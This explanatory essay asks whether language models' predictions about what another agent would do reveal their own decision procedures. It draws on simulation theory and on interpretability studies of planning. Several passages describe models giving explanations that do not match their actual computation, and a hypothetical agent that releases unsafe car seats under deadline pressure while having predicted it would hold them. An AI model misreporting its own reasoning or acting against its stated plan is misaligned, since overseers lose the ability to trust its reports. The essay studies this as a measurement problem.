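# Whether language models' simulated reasoning about agents reveals their own decision procedures

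## Why might reasoning about another agent reveal how the reasoner decides?

Companies now connect large language models to email accounts, payment systems and internal files, where the text they produce has consequences. The same model can describe what another person would do, describe what it would do itself and, given the tools, do it. People who want to predict how a model will act usually have only these descriptions to go on. Their value as evidence depends on what happens inside the model when it produces them.

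In a hypothetical case, a user tells a model about a warehouse manager who learns that a consignment of child car seats has failed its safety inspection the day before it is due for delivery. The user asks what the manager would do, and the model answers that she would hold the consignment and call the customer. The user then asks what the model would do in her job, and it gives the same answer. A week later, the model is given roughly the same job, with access to her inbox and the shipping system and an instruction to clear all outstanding orders by Friday. The email attachments include a failed inspection report for the car seats, and the model will either release the car seats or hold them.

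The manager in the story is a simulated agent, meaning a person, character or AI whose reasoning or choices a model describes or plays in text. An observer frame is a prompt that asks what another agent, such as the manager, would or should do. A self-prediction is the model's statement of what it would do in a situation it is not now in. In an agent frame, the model is in the situation, with access to the inbox and the shipping system in this case, and the experimenter records the choice or tool call it makes.

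A decision procedure is whatever process in a model maps a situation to a choice, including how the choice would change if the situation changed. For example, one model might hold every consignment that has a failed report, while another might hold a consignment only when the failed report is the newest message in the inbox. The two models will often make the same choice, but they will choose differently when the failed report is three weeks old and newer messages have arrived.

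Developers build these models in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to any input, until it is good at predicting the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Novels, court records and management textbooks are full of people making choices, so the model has to learn a great deal about how people behave to predict them well. In post-training, developers adjust the weights further to turn the text predictor into an assistant or agent, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer or tasks that the model completes correctly with tools. What a model has learned about warehouse managers comes mostly from pretraining, while its own behavior when using the shipping system depends a good deal on post-training, so the two may not match. But both stages adjust the same weights, so a change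 meant to alter the model's behavior may well also alter what it writes about managers.

### Predicting people by deciding for them

Philosophers of mind made a similar argument about humans decades before anyone could put the question to a language model. In 1986, Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each published a paper proposing that people work out what someone else will do by using their own minds as a stand-in for the other person's. Alvin Goldman became an early and influential defender of the idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) traces the history of this position, usually called simulation theory.

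Stich and Nichols (1992), two critics of simulation theory, describe in *Folk Psychology* how simulation would have to work. Ordinarily, a person's beliefs and desires feed into a decision-making system, which passes its decision to whatever controls the body, and the person acts. To simulate someone else, the predictor has to disconnect this system from the controls, which simulationists call taking it off-line, and feed it beliefs and desires that are not her own.

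Suppose someone wants to predict whether Frank, who is standing outside the Central Café and would like a beer, will go in. She is at home and does not want a beer. She imagines believing that she is outside the café and that it sells beer, and she imagines wanting one. The system that makes her own decisions processes these pretend states as it would real ones and produces a decision to go in. Because the system is running off-line, she doesn't act on the decision, but instead expects Frank to go in.

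A person can simulate someone else's decision without knowing how minds work. Stich and Nichols illustrate this with two ways of predicting how a new aeroplane will behave at a certain speed. An engineer can calculate the answer from aerodynamic theory, or she can build a model of the plane and watch it in a wind tunnel. Simulating a decision is like the wind-tunnel test, except that the person doesn't have to build a model, because she already has a human decision-making system.

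According to simulation theory, people use the same system to predict others, predict themselves and make actual choices. The source of the inputs and the use of the output differ. Gordon gives the example of a person who wonders what she would do if she believed there was a burglar in the basement. She feeds that belief into the system and sees what decision comes out. If language models work similarly, the answer about the warehouse manager would be a sample of output from the process that later handles the car seats.

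Simulating another person is also supposed to leave traces of the simulator's own views in the prediction. Gordon held that the simulator by default lets her own beliefs and tastes stand in for the other person's, and adjusts only where she notices a relevant difference. Someone who finds candidate A the obvious choice will expect an acquaintance to vote for A, until she remembers things the acquaintance has said and tries to imagine the vote from that person's point of view. She then has to set aside her own preference, which is hard and which people often fail to do. People do tend to assume that others know what they themselves know, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts such egocentric errors in favour of simulation theory.

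The rival account is called theory-theory. On this view, people predict one another using stored information about how minds work, much of it unconscious. Its adherents disagree about whether children build up this information from evidence or are born with the core of it. For example, it might include the rule that if someone wants an outcome and believes an action will bring it about, then, other things being equal, she will decide to do it. Frank wants a beer and believes he can get one by going in, so he will go in. The prediction is the same as before, but the predictor has made no decision, real or pretend. She has applied what she knows about people, much as she would apply what she knows about falling objects to a cup near the edge of a table.

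Stich and Nichols use "theory" to mean any stored body of information about a domain, including information held in a neural network's connection strengths without sentences or rules. The absence of a list of psychological laws in a language model is therefore not evidence that it simulates.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor pointed out to Stich and Nichols that the decision-making system might itself consult an internal theory of rational choice, in which case a simulator would be using a theory after all. Stich and Nichols accepted this and revised their distinction. Simulation theory is now correct if people predict decisions with the same system that makes their ordinary decisions, however that system works, and theory-theory is correct if they rely on a store of information that ordinary deciding doesn't use. This distinction assumes nothing about brains, so it also applies to the model in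 the warehouse. We can ask whether whatever produces the sentence "she would hold the consignment" also contributes to the model's decisions when it is using the shipping system itself.

Gordon thought simulation was the simpler explanation, because a person needs a decision-making system anyway and he saw no reason to suppose that she also has a second, descriptive copy of its habits. Stich and Nichols answered that a simulator avoids the need for this extra data but requires special machinery to run the system off-line, supply pretend inputs and read the output as a prediction. A theorist does need the data, but can use it through an ability everyone must already have, that of applying stored knowledge to particular cases. Goldman replied that everyone needs the off-line machinery too, because people make conditional plans. For example, while a group is still choosing a restaurant, the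 driver may work out the route to one of the candidates. Goldman took this to be her decision-making system running on a pretend goal.

That example matters here because it concerns a plan, and Stich and Nichols (1995) disputed it in *Second Thoughts on Simulation*. The driver might be predicting her own behaviour from a theory of herself, or she might simply be solving a routing problem, much as an engineer works out how to bridge a river, without pretending or predicting anything. Stich and Nichols added that if such plans come from a theory, errors in the theory would easily explain why people sometimes fail to do what they had planned. Simplicity seems to favour simulation less for language models than for people. Theory-theory requires a large stock of information about human conduct, which seemed a lot to attribute to a human mind, but pretraining supplies that information whether or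 not the model ever decides anything.

### What the errors show

Mistaken predictions are more useful for choosing between the accounts than correct ones, which seldom help because a good theory and a faithful simulation give the same answer wherever both work. Suppose people have a quirk that hardly anyone knows about. A simulator should reproduce it in her predictions without knowing it exists, because she is using her own decision-making process, which has the same quirk. Someone who relies on a theory that leaves out the quirk will miss it. Stich and Nichols call predictions "cognitively penetrable" when their accuracy depends on what the predictor knows about the domain, and they argued in 1992 that predictions of behaviour are thoroughly penetrable.

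Stich and Nichols gave three main examples of behavior that people predict wrongly. In one experiment, shoppers rated the quality of identical garments and strongly preferred the ones on the right. Most people expect that they would notice no difference and pick one at random. In another, the psychologist Ellen Langer used one-dollar tickets for an office lottery. Some buyers chose their ticket and others were given one. When the seller later offered to buy the tickets back, buyers who had been given a ticket asked for $1.96 on average, while those who had chosen one asked for $8.67. Stich described the experiment to large classes, and almost no student predicted the gap. In the third, people took a test that seemed to show they had a talent for telling real suicide notes from fake ones, and then learned that the results were bogus. Many still believed they had the talent. Almost everyone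 expects such a belief to disappear along with the evidence for it, and Stich and Nichols note that a generation of psychologists relied on that expectation whenever they deceived participants and then explained the deception.

A simulation can go wrong in the decision-making system or in its inputs, and the simulationists blamed the inputs. *Second Thoughts on Simulation* reports that the psychologist Paul Harris pointed out a difference in the suicide-note experiment. Participants first received the good news and only later its retraction, while someone who reads about the experiment gets both in a single story and never has the chance to believe the good news naively. Goldman and Harris objected to the lottery example on similar grounds. Each of Langer's buyers met only one of the two conditions and then had days to get used to the ticket, whereas Stich's students heard about both conditions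 within a minute or two.

Stich and Nichols thought this challenge was reasonable and liked that it could be tested. They tried Harris's procedure, with the delay restored, on a handful of students, most of whom still got the answer wrong. They also cited a re-enactment of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which ordinary people had followed instructions to give a stranger what they took to be severe electric shocks. Observers who watched one participant go to the maximum shock still badly underestimated how many others would, even when they had played the participant's part themselves.

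In *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation* (1996), Nichols, Stich and colleagues reran the lottery experiment more carefully, letting predictors see the whole procedure. Thirty participants were either given a ticket for a $30 prize or chose one, spent about five minutes judging whether sentences were grammatical, and then named a price for selling the ticket back. Those given a ticket asked for $1.60 on average, and those who chose one asked for $6.29. The researchers then showed 77 other people a video of someone going through one version of the procedure and asked them to predict that person's price. The average prediction was $7.82 for the person who chose a ticket and $9.37 for the person who was given one. After the researchers discarded predictions above $15, the averages were $4.62 and $3.47, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant.

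Because these observers came from the same pool as the participants and had watched the whole thing, Nichols and colleagues thought neither excuse applied. The result is somewhat weaker than they suggested. The trimmed predictions do differ in the right direction, by $1.15 against a true gap of $4.69, and with groups this small a modest effect can easily fail to reach significance. Other psychologists also had trouble reproducing the lottery effect itself. Nichols, Stich and Leslie (1995), in *Choice Effects and the Ineffectiveness of Simulation*, replied that this did not matter because their own participants had shown the effect, whatever its cause, and a simulator watching the tape should have reproduced it. That seems right, but it means the argument depends heavily on thirty people. It is also unclear what the effect means. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) note that people who chose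 a ticket may be more reluctant to part with it without believing that it is more likely to win.

The same reply contains a case that bears more closely on self-prediction. Loewenstein and Adler let university students examine a mug with the school's logo on it. About half of them then imagined owning the mug and marked on a form the prices at which they would give it up. Afterwards, every student got a mug and a real offer for it. In one group, the students who had made predictions expected to want $3.73 on average but actually wanted $5.40, while those who had made no prediction wanted $6.46. Owning a thing raises the price people put on it, which economists call the endowment effect. The students were predicting their own behavior, so a difference between two minds cannot explain the error, which must come from the inputs. Nichols and colleagues argue that if people cannot accurately pretend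 something as simple as owning a mug they have just held, it is hard to explain why everyday predictions succeed so often.

A simulationist can still answer that the effect comes from actually having the mug and that imagining ownership does not produce it. Stich and Nichols warned about answers of this kind because pretend inputs always differ from real ones in some way, so no experiment could count against the simulationist unless she states in advance which features have to match.

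Heal argued that what people know or believe can also affect a simulation, so a prediction's sensitivity to knowledge does not settle which process produced it. The critics, Stich and Nichols, conceded this in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation* (1997), and *Rethinking Co-cognition*, a later reply to Heal, lists it among the points of agreement between the two sides. By then the critics had also stopped asking which theory was correct. "Simulation" had become a label for several different processes, some of which plainly exist, while the off-line kind driven by pretence was still disputed.

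The lottery experiment shows why a single account was unlikely to explain every prediction. The observers who missed the effect of choosing a ticket also had to predict how the person on the tape would judge fifteen sentences, and they got 84% right, taking the researchers' own view of the grammar as correct. Harris had argued that people make such predictions by reading the sentence, noticing whether it sounds right to them and assuming that other speakers would agree. Stich and Nichols found this entirely plausible. So the observers probably used their own linguistic competence to predict the grammar judgments and something else to predict the effect of choosing a ticket. Heal proposed a similar division. In her view, simulation covers cases in which one thought leads to another for a reason, as when someone who wants sushi and believes that a phone call will bring it decides to call. Predicting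 how a drug will affect someone's mood requires information about its effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers in the field now expect some mixture of simulation and theory but don't agree on the proportions.

### From people to language models

A language model uses the same weights to predict what a manager would do and to act in her shipping system itself, but it may use different computations for each. A large network can perform many computations, and which of them contribute to an answer depends on the prompt. A similar question arises about people. Theory-theorists and simulationists disagreed about which parts of the mind produce a person's predictions and which produce her choices, though theory-theorists never denied that one brain produces both.

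Heal imagined a mind with two decision-making mechanisms that follow the same principles, one turning real beliefs and desires into decisions and the other turning imagined beliefs and desires into imagined decisions. Heal used the case to argue that simulation should be defined without reference to mechanisms. Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft objected that two mechanisms are less economical than one, and that in people imagined decisions mix freely with real beliefs. The case raises a practical worry about language models, because two matching mechanisms stop giving matching answers if only one of them changes. If post-training altered the computation that drives tool calls but not the one that describes managers, the model would continue to describe managers as acting the way it used to act.

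Even a single shared mechanism may give away less than one would hope. A good simulator replaces her own desires with the other person's. If a language model did the same for a ruthless warehouse manager, its answer would show how it gets from a set of desires to a choice, and very little about which desires guide it when it acts. For the answer to reveal the model's own decision procedure, the same computation has to run in the observer frame and the agent frame, and it has to run with the same preferences. Gordon's point about minimal pretending suggests where that is likeliest: in predictions about people of whom the prompt tells the model almost nothing, so that its own inclinations fill the gaps. Theory-theory has its own explanation for such predictions, though. The gaps might be filling up with whatever the training text made typical of managers. (Playing a character raises further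 difficulties about whose preferences are at work.)

Simulation also depends on similarity between the simulator and the agent being simulated. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that if he imagines being a suspension bridge in a high wind, what he imagines depends on what he knows about physics, and he asked why imagining being another person should be any different. Heal and Goldman answered that people resemble each other in the relevant ways and do not resemble bridges. Frank Jackson replied that the simulator must then be relying on a theory that people are alike. The usual answer is that the resemblance has to exist but the simulator need not believe in it. Even if that is right, a researcher who wants to infer a model's decision procedure from its predictions needs evidence of the resemblance.

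Designers of earlier artificial agents could choose whether an agent predicted others by simulating them or by applying a separate model. *Towards A Theory-Of-Mind-Inspired Generic Decision-Making Framework* (Polceanu and Buche, 2014) describes an animated mouse called Max that is designed to simulate, interpreting another mouse's behaviour through its own motor and action representations. Other designers gave their robots a separate model of human team-mates, taken from cognitive science, which is closer to theory-theory. In the paper's survey, simulating systems do well among agents like themselves but have more trouble as the differences grow, because someone has to map the other agent's characteristics onto the simulator's own. A language model instead acquires its method through training, perhaps a different one for different kinds of question, and researchers have to find out which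 it uses. The argument from similarity suggests that they are more likely to find simulation in a model's predictions about a copy of itself than in its predictions about a human.

Three claims are easy to confuse here, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others. The most modest is that the model's prediction matches its own choice, as when it predicts that the manager would hold the car seats and also holds them itself. A stronger claim is that the same computation produces both the prediction and the choice. The third is that the model can accurately report its procedure, so that its explanation of why it would hold the car seats is true of the process that produces that choice.

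Matching outputs can come from quite different processes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical super-reasoner called Rosanna who forms a perfect mental picture of a yellow banana by working out, from detailed knowledge of vision, what it must look like. Her picture matches what someone looking at a banana sees, but her visual system had no part in making it. A well-read language model is similarly well placed to work out a manager's decision from its knowledge of managers, without using its own decision-making. The same process can also produce different outputs. A person picturing the Golden Gate Bridge uses the same visual machinery as a person looking at a banana, but the results have nothing in common. A model might likewise use its own decision-making on the manager's problem and reach a different answer than it would for itself, because the prompt gave the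 manager different priorities.

Sharing a decision procedure with another agent does not ensure that a reasoner can report that procedure accurately. When experimenters asked the shoppers who preferred the right-hand garments whether position had influenced them, virtually all of them denied it. Similarly, native speakers of a language can predict one another's judgments of a sentence by consulting their own, and can often point to the word that sounds wrong, without being able to state the grammatical rules they are following.

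Which of the claims matters depends on what someone wants from the model's text. A warehouse owner who only wants to know whether the model will ship failed goods needs only matching outputs, provided she has checked them across the situations she cares about. If she wants to predict what the model will do in situations nobody has checked, a shared procedure would give her a reason to expect the match to continue, but a coincidence of outputs would not. If she wants to use the model's explanation to learn why it acted, she needs that explanation to be accurate.

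The old test of comparing predictions with choices suits language models better than people in one respect. Harris objected that a person predicting a participant's behavior never receives quite what the participant received. With a language model, an experimenter can put the same inbox, inspection report and deadline into both prompts and change only the final request, which either asks what the manager would do or tells the model to carry on with the work. She can repeat this with many small variations, such as moving the report up or down the inbox or raising the cost of a late delivery, and see whether predictions and choices shift together. The inputs still differ, because the request and the presence of tools are part of what the model receives, but they differ far less than reading about an experiment differs from taking part in one.

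Choosing a quirk to test is harder with a language model than it was with Stich's undergraduates, who missed the lottery effect because they had never heard of it. A language model's training text very probably describes and explains the lottery effect, the endowment effect and the preference for right-hand garments, so the model could correctly predict a human shopper's behavior from a good theory alone. A better test would use a quirk of the model's own that its training text doesn't describe, such as a habit of releasing consignments when the inspection report is a scanned image. Suppose the model predicted that a thinly described manager would do the same, and stopped predicting this once further training had removed the habit from its own conduct. That pattern would be hard to explain by a stored theory of managers. The experimenter would still have to rule out the simpler possibility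 that the model can't read the scan. In that case it would miss the failed inspection both when deciding for itself and when predicting the manager's decision, and its two answers would agree because of the reading failure, not because it used the same decision procedure for both.

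## How does writing a plan off-line differ from predicting the next token?

The model in the warehouse runs the same way whether it is describing the manager, predicting its own actions or releasing a consignment. It takes in a text and computes a probability for every token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) that could come next. Software chooses one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. A tool call is also a string of tokens, which a program outside the model reads and carries out.

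The probability of a whole text is therefore a product, with one factor for each token:

p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here x₁ is the first token, x₂ the second and so on, and the upright bar means "given". Each factor is p(next token | text so far).

Suppose the text ends with "so she would". The model converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, some of which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. At the last token, the final layer produces a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, the scores might be 2 for "hold", 1 for "call" and 0 for "release". A function called softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1. It then divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities of about 67%, 24%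 and 9%. The software can take the most likely token every time, which is called greedy decoding, or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. If it draws "hold", the text now ends with "so she would hold", and the next run through the network, or forward pass, starts from that text.

A reader of the finished sentence sees only the token the model produced. With greedy decoding, that token would be "hold" every time, and the reader would never see that "release" had a 9% probability.

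Pretraining minimises the sum of −log p(next token | text so far) over real documents, which makes their tokens as probable as possible. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) notes that the text so far always comes from the real document during training, but in use it includes what the model has just written.

None of this settles whether the model looks ahead. The product formula holds for any text, including a novel whose author worked out the whole plot before typing the first word. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) notes that the formula is only one way to break up the probability of a text, and that one could equally well start from the last token and work backwards. The formula describes how text comes out, and the training objective describes what developers reward, but the computation in between may or may not look ahead. Good prediction sometimes even requires a little foresight.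 After "Someone who handles financial records is", the right next token is "an" because the word after that is probably "accountant".

### Three things called planning

Researchers use "planning" for at least three things, and they support different conclusions about what a model will do later.

Internal look-ahead happens inside a forward pass, when the network represents something it has yet to write and uses it to choose the current token. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) calls this implicit planning, because the plan exists only in the model's activations. An experimenter who can find and alter the representation can show that it affects the rest of the response, but she learns much less about a different conversation, where the network will compute its activations afresh.

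A written plan is text that the model produces before acting and keeps in its context while it acts. In *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning*, Deng, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained agents to write plans that describe the current state, propose a series of actions and predict the state that should follow each one. The agent then chooses its action with the plan in its input, which can be written as p(action | situation, plan). At every turn it can continue with the old plan, write a new one or act without one. For web browsing, Deng and colleagues cut the plans in the training data to at most two steps because the results of each step were uncertain.

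A written plan can influence the action, since the model computes every later token from text that includes the plan. But the plan may also be a by-product of a choice the network had already made. Maar and colleagues point to experiments in which researchers nudged models towards wrong answers and the models then wrote reasoning that supported those answers. Training data can also include plans written after the actions. In the main version of Deng and colleagues' system, a second model reconstructed the plans from complete records of finished runs, including what the agent did next. An agent trained on such examples may learn to write plans that match its actions without learning to base its actions on its plans. Editing the plan and seeing whether the action changes would help to show whether the plan influences the action.

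An off-line plan, such as the answer about the warehouse manager, is written for an imagined situation with nothing connected that would carry it out. When the model later gets access to the shipping system, that answer is usually gone because it belonged to another conversation. In that case, it can't have caused the model to hold the car seats. If the plan and the action agree, the agreement has to come from something they share, such as the weights and the details in both prompts.

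In one respect this makes an off-line plan better evidence than a written one. A model that holds the car seats without its plan in view must have reached the same result twice, while a model with the plan in view might just be following instructions it wrote. But the product formula doesn't force p(plan | imagined situation) to agree with p(action | actual situation), because they are probabilities given different texts.

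### Does the network look ahead?

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) was an early attempt to answer this question. When a network processes a token, it leaves intermediate results that later tokens can draw on. During training, an error in predicting the twentieth token can therefore change how the network learns to process the fifth. The model might learn to compute things at the fifth token that don't help predict the sixth but will help later, which Wu and colleagues called pre-caching. Alternatively, whatever helps predict the sixth token may happen to help with the twentieth as well, which they called the breadcrumbs hypothesis.

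To separate the two, they trained a "myopic" version of GPT-2, a small older model, by blocking the training signal from later tokens to earlier computations. The myopic model could still use earlier results, but training did not reward it for preparing them for later use. Its average prediction error was 3.40, against 3.28 for the ordinary model (lower is better). A third version, with no access to earlier tokens, scored 5.33. So nearly all the benefit of the earlier text remained without training the model to prepare. On an artificial task built to reward preparation, ordinary training worked well and myopic training failed almost completely, which shows that these networks can learn to prepare when a task requires it. The benefit of preparation also grew with size in a family of models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

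A model can apparently store a good deal for later use, such as the structure of a piece of code, without having settled on what it will write. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) found that tiny models trained on children's stories did much worse under myopic training, with an error of 3.29 against 2.53. In Google's Gemma 2, though, the internal features that mattered most for later tokens relative to the next one contributed less than other features to predicting the words ahead. Rofin and colleagues took this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

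The best-known evidence that is more specific comes from rhyme. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The researchers built an approximate copy of the network out of features, internal elements that each tend to respond to one recognisable concept, to trace how the model reached an output. They then tested their explanations by changing the features in the original model.

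Given a first line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model tended to end with "habit" and changed the wording leading up to it. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like", which sets up the comparison. In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected the features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, the same kind of intervention had an effect only at the line break.

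This is good evidence that a next-token predictor can choose a word in advance and write towards it, but how often it does so is less clear. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the method may have missed them or the model may have been improvising. They also estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

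Tests on other models give mixed results. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count something as planning only if an internal representation causes a later word and also shapes the words before it so that the later word fits. They found planning by this definition when they tested whether models choose correctly between "a" and "an". The largest of five Qwen-3 models from Alibaba, with 14 billion parameters, wrote "an" in over 80% of the cases that called for it, while the two smallest always wrote "a". Switching off features for words like "accountant" made the correct "an" less likely, and amplifying them fivefold in cases that a model had got wrong made it much more likely.

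The results were weaker for rhyming couplets. Hanna and Ameisen could steer the larger models towards a new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with an ordinary success rate of about 60%, but the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words had. The models seemed to carry a rhyme sound forward but make little use of it until near the end of the line.

Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion from tests on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They computed the average difference in internal activity between lines with one rhyme and lines with another, then added that difference at a single token near the end of the first line. This changed both the model's rhyme and the words before it. They then removed the first line and the last word of the second, and asked the model to complete what was left. It supplied a word with the intended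 rhyme more often than chance. Their steering also worked on questions, where pushing a model from "eye" towards "heart" made it write "a" more often and "an" less often.

The two groups may disagree partly because their tests differ. Maar and colleagues removed every other source of the rhyme before testing the words that led up to it. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme, which could easily have hidden a weak effect of the words before it.

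Researchers also disagree about where the plan is. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes, which are simple statistical predictors, to guess the coming rhyme word from a model's internal activity at the line break. The probes worked well on the largest models in all three families tested. Ma and Rui then replaced that activity with activity from a poem that had a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, switched to the other rhyme in up to 63% of attempts, though with only five pairs of poems the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 78%. The replacement had almost no effect on any other model. Those models relied on the rhyming word in the first line instead and did not use the information at the line break, even though the probes could detect it.

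*Emergent Response Planning in LLM* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on the activity of models that had read a prompt but not yet written anything. The probes could predict roughly how long the response would be and how many steps a solution would take. They also beat chance at predicting which animal would appear in a story and which multiple-choice answer the model would give after explaining its reasoning. The probes' accuracy at predicting the animal, and at predicting whether an answer would be correct, was high at the start of a response, fell in the middle and rose again near the end. When asked to estimate the length of their own answers, the models did far worse than the probes.

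Of these results, the multiple-choice one is most like the warehouse case, because it suggests that the explanation may not determine the answer. But Dong and colleagues did not test whether altering the activity changes the answer, so its causal role remains open. Hanna and Ameisen object that a probe could also predict the future output of a program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though the program needs no plan. Much of what a probe predicts may also be predictable from the prompt alone. A request for a detailed history of Rome will get a long response, so a probe could predict the length just by detecting the request.

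How far ahead a model looks probably varies with the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained on text from an artificial grammar mostly encoded the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths encoded information about tokens much further along. The models in all of these experiments are small or old by current standards. Within a model family, larger models generally looked further ahead, and Hanna and Ameisen suggest that training a model on the consequences of its own output should increase the pressure to plan. So today's agents may well look further ahead than Qwen-3 did.

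Even so, these experiments concern words that arrive later in the same response. They don't test whether a word the model represents while describing a manager, such as "hold", is related to the tool call it makes in another conversation. A model's text can also be a poor guide to the computation behind it. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and found that one pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described adding the ones and carrying the 1, the method taught in school. Lindsey and colleagues explain that a model learns to give explanations by imitating those in its training text, but learns to add by a separate process. A plan for the manager's morning could likewise just imitate well how people write plans.

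### False first steps

A plan can also change while the model is carrying it out. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, offer an explanation of why look-ahead often seems so short. They begin by writing the probability of the next token as a weighted sum over complete responses:

p(next token | prompt) = Σ p(next token | response) × p(response | prompt)

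The probability of opening with "an", for example, is the sum of the probabilities of all responses that open with "an". A model that had learned these probabilities exactly would behave as though it had weighed whole responses before writing its first token.

In their account, the weight on each response depends on how common such responses are in that kind of task and how well the response fits the particular prompt. Prompts written by people differ somewhat from text the model produces, so its estimate of fit is uncertain at first and it relies more on how common each response is. As the model adds its own tokens, the text becomes more familiar, fit counts for more, and the plan changes before it stabilizes. The first few tokens may therefore belong to a plan that the model later abandons.

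Yan and colleagues tested this on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. In one experiment, each model listed 60 guesses at the heights of random British adults, starting from 69 different first values. The researchers tried to predict later guesses from the model's internal activity. Their predictions were much worse for guesses further ahead, which fits the earlier findings. But when the distance stayed fixed at eight tokens, predictions improved as the list grew, until they accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in one model's guesses and almost all of it in the other's. Yan and colleagues interpret this as a plan becoming firmer. However, the models used greedy decoding, and if they gradually fell into a repeating pattern, their guesses would become easier to predict whether or not they were planning.

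The other experiment has a correct answer to compare with. The models received 64 numbers drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 and had to continue the series. When the true mean was 10, the first number from Llama-3.1-8B averaged −1.91 over 100 runs, and when the true mean was 0, it averaged −9.63. Later numbers moved back towards the true mean, sometimes overshooting it first. The researchers then gave the model only the 64 numbers it had generated and asked it to continue again. The first numbers now averaged 9.39 and −2.71, much closer to the true means.

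The improvement was not general. With a true mean of −10, Llama's first number was about as far off as before, and with −30 it was slightly further off. The other model, Qwen-2.5-7B, already had smaller errors, and its two sets of first numbers did not differ significantly for any of the seven means. So the early bias seems real for these tasks, but the evidence that a model's own text corrects it comes mostly from one model and a few of the conditions. Yan and colleagues say that free text may behave differently.

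If something similar happens in free text, it complicates comparing a one-shot plan with a long run of actions. A short answer about the warehouse manager consists almost entirely of early tokens, written in response to a human prompt. By its fortieth tool call, the agent in the warehouse is working from a long record of its own notes and decisions. The two could differ because they come from different stages of writing, even if the same decision procedure produces both. An experimenter could test this by having the model work through several pages of imagined orders before it states its plan. If the gap came from false first steps, the extra writing should narrow it.

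Agents also differ from the models in these experiments in what they read as they work. Much of the text the warehouse agent reads comes from customers, inspectors and error messages, so its context may never become as familiar as a list of its own numbers. An angry email at step thirty could disrupt a plan that had been stable since step five. Such disruptions have more chances to occur in longer runs.

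### How small departures add up

Long plans would often fail to match behaviour even if every step were a fair description of what the model tends to do. Suppose the model's off-line plan for the car seats has five steps: open the inspection report, match it to the consignment, place a hold, tell the customer and book a new inspection. Suppose also that, when it acts, it takes each step 90% of the time, provided that it has taken the ones before. The probability that it carries out the whole plan is

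0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59

Suppose a model plans five steps by naming its most likely action at each one, and each action has a 90% chance of being taken if the model has followed the plan so far. Multiplying these chances, as one multiplies token probabilities to get the probability of a text, gives a 59% chance that the model follows the whole plan. It will therefore depart from the plan in about 41 runs out of 100, which doesn't require insincerity or a second decision procedure. The chance of a complete match falls to 35% with ten such steps and 12% with twenty.

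The 59% depends on each 90% applying only to runs that have followed the plan so far. If an experimenter knows only that each step occurred in 90% of all runs, the model could have carried out the whole plan in anywhere from 50% to 90% of them. The figure is 90% if the same tenth of runs missed every step, perhaps because the model never opened the inbox, and 50% if no run missed more than one step. The experimenter therefore needs a record of which steps each run missed, not just an average for each step. Departures scattered evenly over the five steps would look like ordinary variation. But if the model skipped only the hold, and did so whenever Friday was close, its plan would be wrong about the step the warehouse owner most needs to know about.

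## How can a simulated plan be tested against what the model does?

An experimenter has to compare the model's plans and actions in the same situations, including some in which holding the car seats has a downside. If she tested only on quiet days, she would miss a model that plans to hold the seats but doesn't whenever Friday is close.

### Setting up the comparison

The experimenter writes the situation once and uses that text for both the observer frame and the agent frame, changing only the pronouns and the final request. If only the agent frame mentioned that the customer was threatening to cancel, the threat could explain any mismatch. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) also kept the two versions within 15% of each other in length. The experimenter also has to choose between asking what the manager would do and what the manager should do, because a model may predict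 that managers will cut corners and still rate doing so as wrong.

When the facts match, a difference in the answers comes from the frame, although matching the facts doesn't make the frames equivalent. The difference can be large. In one scenario from *ABHBench* (2026), a set of moral choices for AI models, Mistral Small 3.2 chose to shoot 39.0% of the time, and 91.5% of the time when the scenario was rewritten in the third person. Six other models changed little.

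Both frames also need the same options. If the model can answer "it depends" about the manager but must either hold or release the car seats itself, its two answers are hard to compare. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) raised the correlation between one model's stated values and its choices from about 0.2 to about 0.7 just by allowing neutral answers to the value questions. The order of the options should change from run to run, since a model that favours the first option would otherwise look consistent for that reason alone. If the plan is free text, the experimenter should decide in advance which tool calls would count as carrying it out.

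The model has to answer each frame in a separate conversation, so that its prediction is not in view when it acts.

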